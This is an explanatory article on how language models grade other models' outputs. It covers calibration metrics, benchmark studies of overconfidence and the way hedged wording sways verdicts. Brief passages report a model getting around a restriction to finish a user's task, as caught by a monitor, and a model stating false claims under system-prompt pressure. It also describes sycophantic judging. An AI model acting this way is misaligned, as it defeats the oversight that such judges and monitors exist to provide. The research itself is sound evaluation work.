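# Overconfidence and sycophancy in language models used as judges of other models' outputs

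## How language models grade other models, and how a judge is checked

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, learn from text to produce text. Developers and researchers also use them to grade answers, usually ones that another model wrote. A model in this role is called a *judge*, and its *verdict* can be a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of the practice, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Results like these made the use of judges respectable, and it has since become much more common.

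Overconfidence and sycophancy could make language models worse at grading. A judge is overconfident when it is more certain of its verdicts than their accuracy warrants. It is sycophantic when it shifts a verdict toward what a person in the conversation believes or wants, without a good reason. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) lists other, better-known faults: sensitivity to the order of two answers, a preference for long answers, and favouritism toward the judge's own writing. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a similar favouritism toward other models in the judge's family.

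### What a judge receives and returns

Suppose someone asks a model what temperature water boils at on the summit of Mount Everest, and the model answers, "At 100 °C, as it does everywhere." The correct figure is about 70 °C, because the air pressure there is roughly a third of that at sea level. There are three common ways to have a judge grade the answer.

**Scoring one answer.** The judge receives the question, the answer and an instruction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical template, in which the judge acts as an expert evaluator, writes out its reasoning, and then rates the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A competent judge would give the Everest answer a 1 or a 2. Many benchmarks now replace the overall score with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "gives a figure near 70 °C" and "mentions air pressure", and the judge assesses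 each criterion separately.

**Choosing between two answers.** The judge receives the same question, the first answer and a second one, say "About 70 °C, because the air is thinner", and picks the better answer or declares a tie. This is often easier than giving one answer a score, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 per question with ten models to 4,950 with a hundred. Scoring each answer separately avoids this growth, though Zheng and colleagues expected such scores to miss small differences and to shift when the judge is replaced.

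**Checking against a reference answer.** The prompt also contains a correct answer ("About 70 °C"), so the judge only has to compare each answer with it. This helps because a wrong answer in the prompt can mislead a judge even about a problem it can solve when asked separately. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when they told it to solve the problem itself before grading, and to 3 when they had it solve the problem in a separate prompt and then supplied that solution as the reference. In a larger test, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that a reference answer raised the average agreement of 11 open models with human labels from 67.8% to 73.6%. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*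 (2025) examined 12 judges working without a reference and found that they defaulted to generous ratings, since most answers look strong in isolation.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general scheme that covers all of these formats. A judge takes in a type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to grade and, optionally, references. It returns a result and sometimes an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The scheme doesn't include the judge's confidence or anyone else's opinion of the answer. A developer who wants the judge's confidence has to ask for it or extract it from the model's internal probabilities, while opinions can easily get into the prompt along with the item.

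### Where judges work, and why people do not do the job

Judges have four main uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test results it published in September with its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models, contains a current example of each of three of them.

The Legal Agent Benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks of the kind a law partner gives an associate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the resulting documents against expert-written criteria, with a median of 56 per task. A task counts as a success only if every criterion passes, so one mistaken verdict can change the result for the whole task. Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of the criteria but completed 19.09% of the tasks.

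Before release, Anthropic ran about 4,100 safety-test sessions in which one model probed the behaviour of Mythos 5.1 in simulated scenarios. A separate judge, Claude Mythos 5, then scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, including deception, cooperation with misuse and sycophancy.

A judge can monitor what a model does once people are using it. Anthropic runs an automated monitor over its internal traffic, and the monitor found Fable 5.1 getting around a restriction to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked.

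In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training pushes the model toward answers that score higher. Essays and research reports have no answer key, so a judge supplies the score. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, the judge receives the query, the report and a single criterion and returns an integer from 0 to 4. The training program divides this by 4 and feeds the result into the reward. Large developers use similar methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites DeepSeek-V4, whose developers report using a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. A biased judge probably does the most damage when its scores are used in training. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that optimization can amplify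 even small systematic scoring errors, because the model learns whatever earns a high score.

People could do all of this in principle, but the volume is too large. HealthBench, a medical benchmark in the same system card, has over 48,000 rubric items, and Anthropic averaged five trials, so one model's score takes about 240,000 verdicts. Experts are also slow and expensive. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison. An automated grader was faster and cheaper, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. As a result, according to El Filali and Bedar's *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), experts mostly calibrate or validate the cheaper methods, which do the grading.

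### Checking a judge against reference labels

To test a judge, researchers collect a sample of answers and establish the correct verdict on each, either by asking human experts or by an objective check such as running the code. They then compare the judge's verdicts with these correct ones, called *reference labels*. They keep the labels out of the judge's prompt, unlike reference answers, which they include to help it grade.

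Suppose experts have labelled 100 answers, 90 of them good and 10 bad, and a judge has graded the same 100.

| Reference label | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Bad | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The judge is right on 88 + 3 = 91 answers, so its plain accuracy is 91%, but it passes most of the bad answers. The *true positive rate* is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 88 of 90, or 98%. The *true negative rate* is the share of bad answers that it rejects, here 3 of 10, or 30%. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two rates, here 64%, compared with 50% for guessing by coin toss.

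Plain accuracy is misleading here because 90 of the 100 answers are good, so they make up nine tenths of the score. Two other judges grading the same 100 answers show the problem more clearly. One passes every answer without reading it and is 90% accurate. The other, stricter judge passes 80 of the 90 good answers and rejects 9 of the 10 bad ones, which makes it 89% accurate.

| Judge | True positive rate | True negative rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
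|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 98% | 30% | 91% | 64% |
| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Stricter judge | 89% | 90% | 89% | 89% |

The strict judge ranks last by accuracy, below a judge that approves everything. Accuracy becomes more misleading as bad outputs become rarer. If one completion in ten thousand breaks a rule, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

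When violations are rare, accuracy and balanced accuracy can rank judges differently. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compared two judges at Meta on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violated a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses; Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B had higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but A had higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). They argue that A is better for comparing models because it separates violations from harmless responses more sharply. They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for the F1 score, a common alternative that ignores correctly identified negatives. The problem mostly disappears when judges choose between two answers,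 because neither option is rare and plain accuracy is enough.

A judge that passes nearly everything and a judge that rejects nearly everything can have the same balanced accuracy, so both the true positive rate and the true negative rate are needed to show which way a judge errs. These rates are imprecise when they are estimated from few examples. If a judge correctly rejects 3 of 10 bad outputs, its real true negative rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. If 7.5% of outputs are bad, collecting 100 bad ones means labelling more than 1,300 outputs, which brings back the expense that judges were supposed to avoid.

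The reference labels can be unreliable, because experts disagree. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used the majority vote of three physicians as the reference for 1,296 judgments. Its automated grader matched the vote 94.5% of the time. Individual physicians, each compared with a reference built from the other two, averaged 92.3%. The researchers did not conclude that the grader was better than the physicians, because its lead in the stages that deal with evidence came where the physicians' own labels were ambiguous. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports a similar result with newer judges. On a score where 1 is perfect agreement with the physicians' labels, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.850 and GPT-6.1-Sol 0.795, while physicians reached 0.756 with one another. Chehbouni and colleagues object to relying on such comparisons at all, because agreeing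 with human labels proves little if the labels do not capture the intended quality. Their objection is fair for vague criteria like "fluency", but it is less of a concern where an answer is plainly right or wrong.

### The argument in four premises

The case that overconfidence and sycophancy corrupt grades rests on four claims:

1. Language models have these tendencies.
2. The tendencies persist when a model grades instead of answering.
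3. The resulting errors are systematic, so they do not average out.
4. The ordinary checks on a judge miss them.

If any one of them fails, there is much less reason to worry. For example, errors that average out would require only a larger sample.

Few researchers dispute that language models tend to be overconfident and sycophantic, but the degree varies by model and by test. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic overall than its earlier models. But on a test of honesty under pressure, it contradicted its own stated beliefs more often than other recent Claude models, mainly by following system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) that asked for false claims.

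These habits may not carry over to grading, since a judge often has no user to please and an instruction to act as an impartial expert might change how a model behaves. There is some direct evidence that overconfidence does carry over. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared people and GPT-4-Turbo as judges of the same debate transcripts, measuring the model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to its verdicts. The model was consistently overconfident, while the people were underconfident. Because this result covers only one model, which is now old, it shows that judges can be overconfident but not how common the problem is today.

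If a judge's scores scatter evenly around the right value, the average becomes more accurate as answers are added, but if the judge adds half a point to every score, the average stays half a point too high however many answers are included. AISI reports that some studies find consistent biases like this, distinct from random noise. Adding more judges helps only as far as their mistakes differ, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. The direction of a judge's error can also change from one task to another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was the harshest of three leading judges on one set of diagnostic cases, with a mean score of 71% where physicians gave 88%, and the most lenient on a set of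 emergency-room cases. The same correction is therefore unlikely to work for every task.

An ordinary check such as overall accuracy can hide how rarely a judge rejects bad outputs. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models as judges of programming feedback. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with exactly those two rates would be about 91% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two rates, would be roughly 60% and would reveal the problem.

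Balanced accuracy on a test set of neutral prompts does not reveal overconfidence or sycophancy. It measures whether verdicts are correct, not how confident the judge was, so a judge that is certain of its mistakes scores the same as one that makes the same mistakes with less confidence. Neutral prompts also cannot show whether a verdict would have changed if the prompt had mentioned that the developer expected a pass. To test this, a researcher has to have the judge grade the same answer twice, once with the remark and once without it.

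## Overconfidence: when a judge is surer than it is accurate

A verdict of "pass" looks the same whether the judge was nearly certain or close to guessing. The difference matters when a developer accepts confident verdicts automatically and sends doubtful ones to a person, because nobody reviews the confident errors. Researchers test for overconfidence by comparing a judge's confidence in many verdicts with how often those verdicts were right.

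### Three ways to obtain a judge's confidence

The simplest way to measure a judge's confidence is to ask for it. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, showed each judge a question and two answers and told it to return the better answer, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and an explanation, in that order. Asking works with any model and adds almost nothing to the cost. But the model generates the score as text, and the score need not match the judge's real chance of being right. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) also reviews research that found models favour a few round numbers. If a judge gives most of its verdicts a score of 90%, the scores are little help in finding the wrong ones.

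A researcher can also estimate a judge's confidence by asking it the same question several times and counting the verdicts. The verdicts can differ because a model picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Tian and colleagues ran each comparison ten times at a temperature of 0.7, took the majority verdict, and used its share of the votes as the confidence, so eight votes out of ten meant 80%. This takes ten times as much computation as a single verdict, and it measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge that misreads a problem may misread it the same way every time.

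Counting how often a judge repeats a verdict may also reveal little, because repeated verdicts agree so often. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges each compared pairs of answers to 80 prompts, ten times per pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 76% or 82%, depending on which answer came first. Confidence calculated by counting would be 100% for each of these unanimous verdicts, including any that were wrong.

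The third method looks inside the model. Before it writes each word, a language model computes a score for every candidate word or word fragment (a *token*) and converts the scores into probabilities. If the judge has to write A or B, and the two scores are a and b, the probability of A is

p(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

and the confidence is whichever of p(A) and p(B) is larger. A lead of 3 between the scores gives 95%, and a lead of 7 gives 99.9%.

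Token probabilities can be nearly useless for telling a judge's right verdicts from its wrong ones, even though they look like the most direct evidence of what the model computes. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, had GPT-4.1-mini check claims against source texts and return its analysis and verdict in JSON, a structured format common in automated evaluations. On two public benchmarks, over 99% of the verdicts had a token probability above 0.999, whether they were right or wrong. Their explanation is that the probability reflects how fluently the verdict follows from the text before it. Once a judge has written an analysis that leads to "yes", "yes" is almost certain to come next, even if the analysis is mistaken. With three open Qwen3.5 models, wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. Token probabilities were more useful in the grading system of the researchers'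 own company, Indeed, where they were the best or nearly the best signal on three of seven criteria.

Access to token probabilities is also limited. According to Hsiao, Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, and Google withdrew them from Gemini with version 3.0 Pro. Qi and colleagues note that OpenAI supplies them for GPT-5.4 only when the user switches off the model's reasoning.

Researchers have begun to try other signals. Qi and colleagues scan the judge's written analysis for steps that contradict its verdict and for quotations that don't appear in the source. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained a *probe*, a simple statistical model that uses the judge's internal activations to estimate the chance that its verdict is right. Both methods first need a set of verdicts whose correctness is known, and a probe also needs access to the model's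 internals, which companies don't provide for closed models.

### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, with these results:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 60 | 75% | 20 points |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |

*Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size. Here it is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated judge has an error of zero. Confidences usually take many values, so researchers first sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and the result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. The measure also ignores the direction of each gap, so an error of 16 points could come from a judge that is too cautious.

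In this example, the error is all overconfidence. A developer who accepts every verdict above 90% confidence accepts 80 verdicts. At 95% confidence, about 4 of these should be wrong, but 20 are.

The *Brier score* avoids bins. It counts each outcome as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, subtracts the outcome from the confidence, squares the difference and averages over all verdicts. A right verdict at 95% adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The whole sum is

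60 × 0.0025 + 20 × 0.9025 + 12 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.36 = 23.0

which gives a Brier score of 0.23 over 100 verdicts. Lower is better. The 20 confident mistakes contribute 18 of the 23 points. The Brier score is also a *proper* scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief.

A second judge that is right on the same 72 verdicts but reports 72% confidence every time would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.202, better than the first judge's. But its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which verdicts to check, because it is the same for right and wrong ones. The first judge was right more often when it reported high confidence (75%) than when it didn't (60%). If it had reported 75% instead of 95%, its Brier score would have been 0.198, slightly better than the second judge's.

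Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure this ability to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant judge gets 0.5, the same as chance, and the first judge gets 0.56. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a judge can rank its verdicts well and still be badly calibrated. A developer needs both properties, and a study that reports only one gives little information about the other.

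How well a judge's confidence matches its accuracy depends on the task as well as the judge. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) asked judges for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight kinds of task from school mathematics to summaries and code. For the eight main judges, all small open models, Brier scores (lower is better) ranged from 0.125 to 0.875. Each test had only 24 answers, which exaggerates the extremes, but the average of 0.414 is still much worse than the 0.25 a judge would score by saying 50% every time. A good calibration result on one task is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another.

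### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

Tian and colleagues ran the most direct test of overconfidence in judges. They used the benchmark from *JudgeBench* (2024), which has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions: 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the benchmark kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each pair therefore has one correct and one incorrect answer in much the same style, and the reference labels come from answer keys and automatic checks.

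Tian and colleagues tested 14 models by asking for their confidence and by repeating the question. They also tested eight of these models using token probabilities. The table shows each model's accuracy when asked for its confidence, and its calibration error in percentage points under each method.

| Judge | Accuracy | Error: asking | Error: repeating | Error: token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
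| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 | 13 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 16 | 18 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 66% | 27 | 18 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 60% | 31 | 15 | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 33 | 42 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 36 | 48 | 51 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 47 | 54 | 54 |
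| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 30 | 14 | – |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 57 | 67 | 66 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 | 69 | 65 |

GPT-4o, then a popular choice of judge, was right about half the time and had a calibration error of 39 to 47 points. The best models did far better. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose to 85% when it voted ten times, with a calibration error of 7 points. Only five of the 14 judges had a lower calibration error when they voted ten times than when they were asked for their confidence, so ten times the computation often produced a worse estimate.

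Under the asking method, the judges in the table seem to have stated roughly the same high confidence regardless of their ability, and the strong ones were better calibrated mainly because they made fewer mistakes. A judge's accuracy plus its calibration error equals its average confidence if it is overconfident at every level, and is otherwise an upper limit on that average. This sum is between 82 and 95 for 13 of the 14 judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash is the exception, at 70). It is 89 for both GPT-4o, which was right half the time, and Qwen3, which was right three quarters of the time. With repetition, the sum reaches 98 or 99 for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, as expected if their ten runs nearly always agreed.

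Tian and colleagues also propose a measure, the TH-Score, and a way to combine several judges. The published TH-Scores are about half what the printed formula gives, and some models' scores differ between tables, so the standard measures are safer to use.

### How a judge scores below 50% on a choice of two

Six of the 14 judges were right less than half the time, although a coin toss would pick the correct answer in 50% of pairs. The likely reason is JudgeBench's scoring rule. JudgeBench presented each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time to account for judges' sensitivity to order, and gave no credit when a judge picked the correct answer only once. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) describes testing in both orders as standard practice. Under JudgeBench's rule, a judge that guesses at random scores 25%, because it must guess correctly both times, and a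 judge that always picks the first answer scores zero.

Tian and colleagues do not say whether they reversed the order, but their results suggest that they did. Their result for GPT-4o, 49.7%, is very close to the 50.9% that JudgeBench reports under the rule with a plain prompt, and it is hard to see how else Mistral-Nemo could have scored as low as 20%.

If they did use the rule, it inflated the calibration errors. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the correct answer both times on 50 pairs, picks the incorrect answer both times on 10, and changes its verdict with the order on the other 40. Its individual verdicts are right 70% of the time, because it is always right on the 50 pairs and right half the time on the 40. If it reports 70% confidence each time, it is perfectly calibrated on individual verdicts. But the rule counts only the 50 pairs as correct, so its measured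 accuracy is 50% and its calibration error is 20 points. Some of GPT-4o's 39-point error could have arisen this way.

GPT-4o may also have been at a disadvantage because the pairs come from questions that it answers inconsistently. *JudgeBench* tested this with a second set of pairs built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's accuracy was 64% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 45% on its own. GPT-4o did not do worse on its own pairs, scoring 57% on them and 54% on Claude's, though Claude's pairs may have been harder for every judge.

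Radharapu and colleagues found smaller calibration errors on the same benchmark, JudgeBench. They asked eight judges for their confidence on 620 pairs, and the errors ranged from 11 to 26 points. A 70-billion-parameter Llama had an error of about 15 points, compared with 47 for Llama-3.3-70B in Tian and colleagues' test. The prompts probably account for part of the difference. Radharapu and colleagues told each judge to express its uncertainty before it gave a verdict, and found that reasoning with hedging phrases improved calibration. Tian and colleagues' format put the verdict and the score before the explanation, so a model without a separate reasoning step gave both without reasoning first.

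Even the better-calibrated scores were a poor guide to which verdicts were wrong. In Radharapu and colleagues' comparison on JudgeBench, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.69 for seven judges. At the bottom of that range, choosing verdicts to recheck by stated confidence would be no better than choosing them at random. With repetition, the Llama judges were overconfident, while the Qwen and GPT-OSS judges were underconfident.

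The difficulty of the test matters at least as much as the method. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark, the same eight judges had calibration errors of only 1 to 8 points when asked for their confidence. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the judges' higher accuracy, which makes habitual overstatement look like good calibration. A judge that reports 95% confidence every time has an error of 2 points on a set where it is right 93% of the time and 35 points on a set where it is right 60% of the time. Their probe was better calibrated than stated confidence for every judge on JudgeBench, but it was underconfident on RewardBench.

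### Newer models: answering questions

Much of this evidence concerns models from 2024 and 2025. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including several later ones, but had them answer questions instead of grading answers. Its 200 private four-option questions are divided equally among spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered the full set three times, giving a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer.

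Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person's score is weak evidence about people in general. Gemini was the most accurate, at 83% compared with 76% for Opus, but Opus had a lower calibration error, at 7 points compared with 9. Opus was somewhat underconfident in all four categories.

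Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse (higher) than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence each time. Even a well-calibrated model can miss this baseline, because a Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that always states its own accuracy as its confidence scores worst when that accuracy is near 50%. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the five, was right 67% of the time and scored 0.191. If it had stated 67% confidence on every question, it would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.22. By this fairer comparison, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did badly. It was right 55% of the time and scored 0.367, whereas stating 55% every time would have scored about 0.25. It was also one of the newest models in the test, so a recent release date does not guarantee good calibration.

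ffrench-Constant and colleagues also ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The standard level scored 0.117 and the high level 0.121, both better than the low level's 0.141. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation. Developers often choose small, cheap models as judges because of the volume of verdicts, and this result suggests that the saving may come at the expense of calibration.

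It is uncertain how much of this carries over to grading, because the format of a question alone can greatly change calibration. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) put 4,326 short factual questions to GPT-4o, first without answer options and then with four. With the options, its accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its calibration error fell from 45 points to 4. But on JudgeBench its calibration error was 39 points or more, even though a judge that compares two answers also chooses from a list. Harder questions and stricter scoring may explain the difference, but the example shows that it is risky to use a question-answering test to predict how a model will behave as a judge.

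### Newer models: grading

Hsiao, a researcher at Cisco, tested whether the usual advice to prefer token probabilities over stated confidence still applies to recent models used as judges. The study covers 18 models and three collections of graded text. Its main test of calibration uses AggreFact, in which the judge decides whether a source supports a claim. Ten leading models each judged 2,700 claims, 300 from each of nine tasks. Five belong to an older group that Hsiao calls "pre-2025", although it includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in 2025.

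The basic prompt asks for "True" or "False" and a confidence from 0 to 100, with a rubric that defines the scale. For instance, a score of 95 or more means the answer is trivially obvious, and 45 to 54 means either answer is defensible. Hsiao then added a warning and a debate. The warning begins "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and tells the judge to look for reasons it might be wrong. In the debate, the judge argues for "True", argues for "False" and then decides, all within a single response.

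| Judge | Group | Calibration error: basic prompt | Calibration error: with both additions | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Older | 8.0 | 4.1 | −1.1 |
| o1 | Older | 11.0 | 5.8 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Older | 11.2 | 4.4 | −2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Older | 8.4 | 5.9 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Older | 17.7 | 13.5 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Newer | 9.7 | 7.6 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Newer | 12.7 | 9.1 | +0.6 |
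| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Newer | 9.1 | 3.3 | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Newer | 10.2 | 8.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Newer | 13.1 | 11.2 | −0.3 |

The prompt additions lowered every judge's calibration error. They also lowered the older models' balanced accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points, but raised the newer models' by 0.7. Hsiao attributes this difference to the newer models' ability to follow a more elaborate prompt without losing track of the verdict.

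Hsiao also tested the warning and the debate separately, and nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from the warning. The warning alone cut the calibration error by 4.5 points in the older models and 3.6 in the newer ones. The debate alone left the error almost unchanged but spread the scores over more of the scale, which makes it easier to set a threshold. Adding the debate to the warning raised the newer models' balanced accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered the older models' by 1.0.

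A second passage in the warning tells the judge that it is especially overconfident when it answers "False", and that a valid reading often makes the claim true. This suited the AggreFact test, where Claude Sonnet 4.5, for one, was too sure of its rejections. But it could lead a judge that already passes too many bad answers to pass even more. A blanket warning about overconfidence would also harm an underconfident judge. A developer should therefore check which way a judge errs before using the warning.

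The comparison with token probabilities is narrower than the calibration test. It covers four GPT models, the only recent leading models in the study that still return these probabilities. The models judged summaries that experts had rated for consistency, coherence and relevance. The token method, G-Eval, has the judge rate a summary on a numerical scale, then averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge puts 70% on a 4 and 30% on a 5, the score is 4.3. Hsiao measured how closely each kind of score followed the experts' ratings, and how much this agreement depended on whether the quality was fairly objective, like consistency, or more subjective, like relevance.

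The token method performed better across the three qualities with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while stated confidence performed better with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Stated confidence also agreed more closely with the experts with each successive GPT model, while the token method's agreement went up and down. This is good evidence that stated confidence has become a useful signal, but it does not show that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities, because this part of the study did not compare their calibration errors. The two methods also used different prompts, which may account for some of stated confidence's advantage.

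### Are judges still overconfident?

Language models used as judges are generally overconfident, though by much less than the figures for GPT-4o on JudgeBench suggest. Hsiao's results better show the size of the problem in leading judges. Those judges graded one claim at a time, so there was no answer order to reverse, and the scoring rule did not inflate the errors. With the basic prompt, the five newer models had calibration errors of 9 to 13 points. Calibration error doesn't show whether a judge is too confident or too cautious, but a warning against overconfidence reduced it in all ten judges, which suggests that they had been too confident.

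The same results suggest that the problem is not disappearing as models improve. The older and newer models can be compared fairly because they were about equally accurate on AggreFact under the basic prompt, with balanced accuracy between 81% and 83%. Their average calibration error was also the same, at 11 points. With both additions, the error was 7 points for the older models and 8 for the newer ones, and GPT-4o remained better calibrated than either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. Better models will look better calibrated on any fixed benchmark as they make fewer mistakes on it. If they keep stating the same high confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy will return when they grade harder work, which developers tend to give stronger judges.

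No study here measures a leading 2026 model on pairs as difficult for it as JudgeBench was for GPT-4o. The newest judge in these tests, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, but Hsiao deliberately left out mathematics, programming and most work by agents, which can often be checked automatically. Until there is such a study, a developer who wants to accept verdicts above some level of confidence has to label a sample from their own task and count how many of the confident verdicts are wrong.

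## Preferring answers that sound certain

A judge may favour answers that are written with certainty, for example by giving "About 70 °C" a higher mark than "I'm not sure, but about 70 °C". This fault is different from overconfidence, which means being too sure of its own verdicts, and a judge can have either one without the other.

Suppose two judges each grade 100 correct answers twice, once in plain wording and once with a hedge such as "I'm not sure" added.

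| Judge | Plain answers passed | Confidence | Hedged answers passed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90% | 70 | 70% |
| B | 70 | 95% | 70 | 95% |

Every answer is correct, so a pass is always the right verdict. Judge A's confidence matches its accuracy on both sets, so a calibration test would not detect that it passes 20 fewer answers when they contain a hedge. Hedges don't change Judge B's verdicts, but it is overconfident by 25 points.

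Even a well-calibrated judge may prefer answers that sound certain. On JudgeBench, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that GPT-6 was wrong in only 2.0% of the verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence. This result doesn't show whether GPT-6 marks down hedged answers. To test that, a researcher has to keep an answer's content fixed and vary the wording.

### The EMBER benchmark

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether expressions of certainty or doubt affect a judge's verdict. Its first part has 2,000 model answers to factual questions, which people labelled right or wrong. GPT-4o made two more versions of each answer, one with a strengthener such as "I am confident" and one with a weakener such as "I'm not sure", and people checked the results. The judge received the question, a reference answer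 and one version, and had to decide whether that version was correct.

The table covers the 1,000 answers that GPT-4 wrote, of which 844 were correct and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Correct answers passed: plain | With strengthener | With weakener | Wrong answers rejected: plain | With weakener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
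| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

(Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favours hedged answers. Their separate results for the two sets of questions contradict this, so its row here combines those.)

When answers contained hedges, every judge passed fewer correct answers and rejected more incorrect ones. GPT-4o's pass rate for correct answers fell by 19 percentage points. When answers contained strengtheners (words that express certainty), most judges also passed slightly fewer correct answers.

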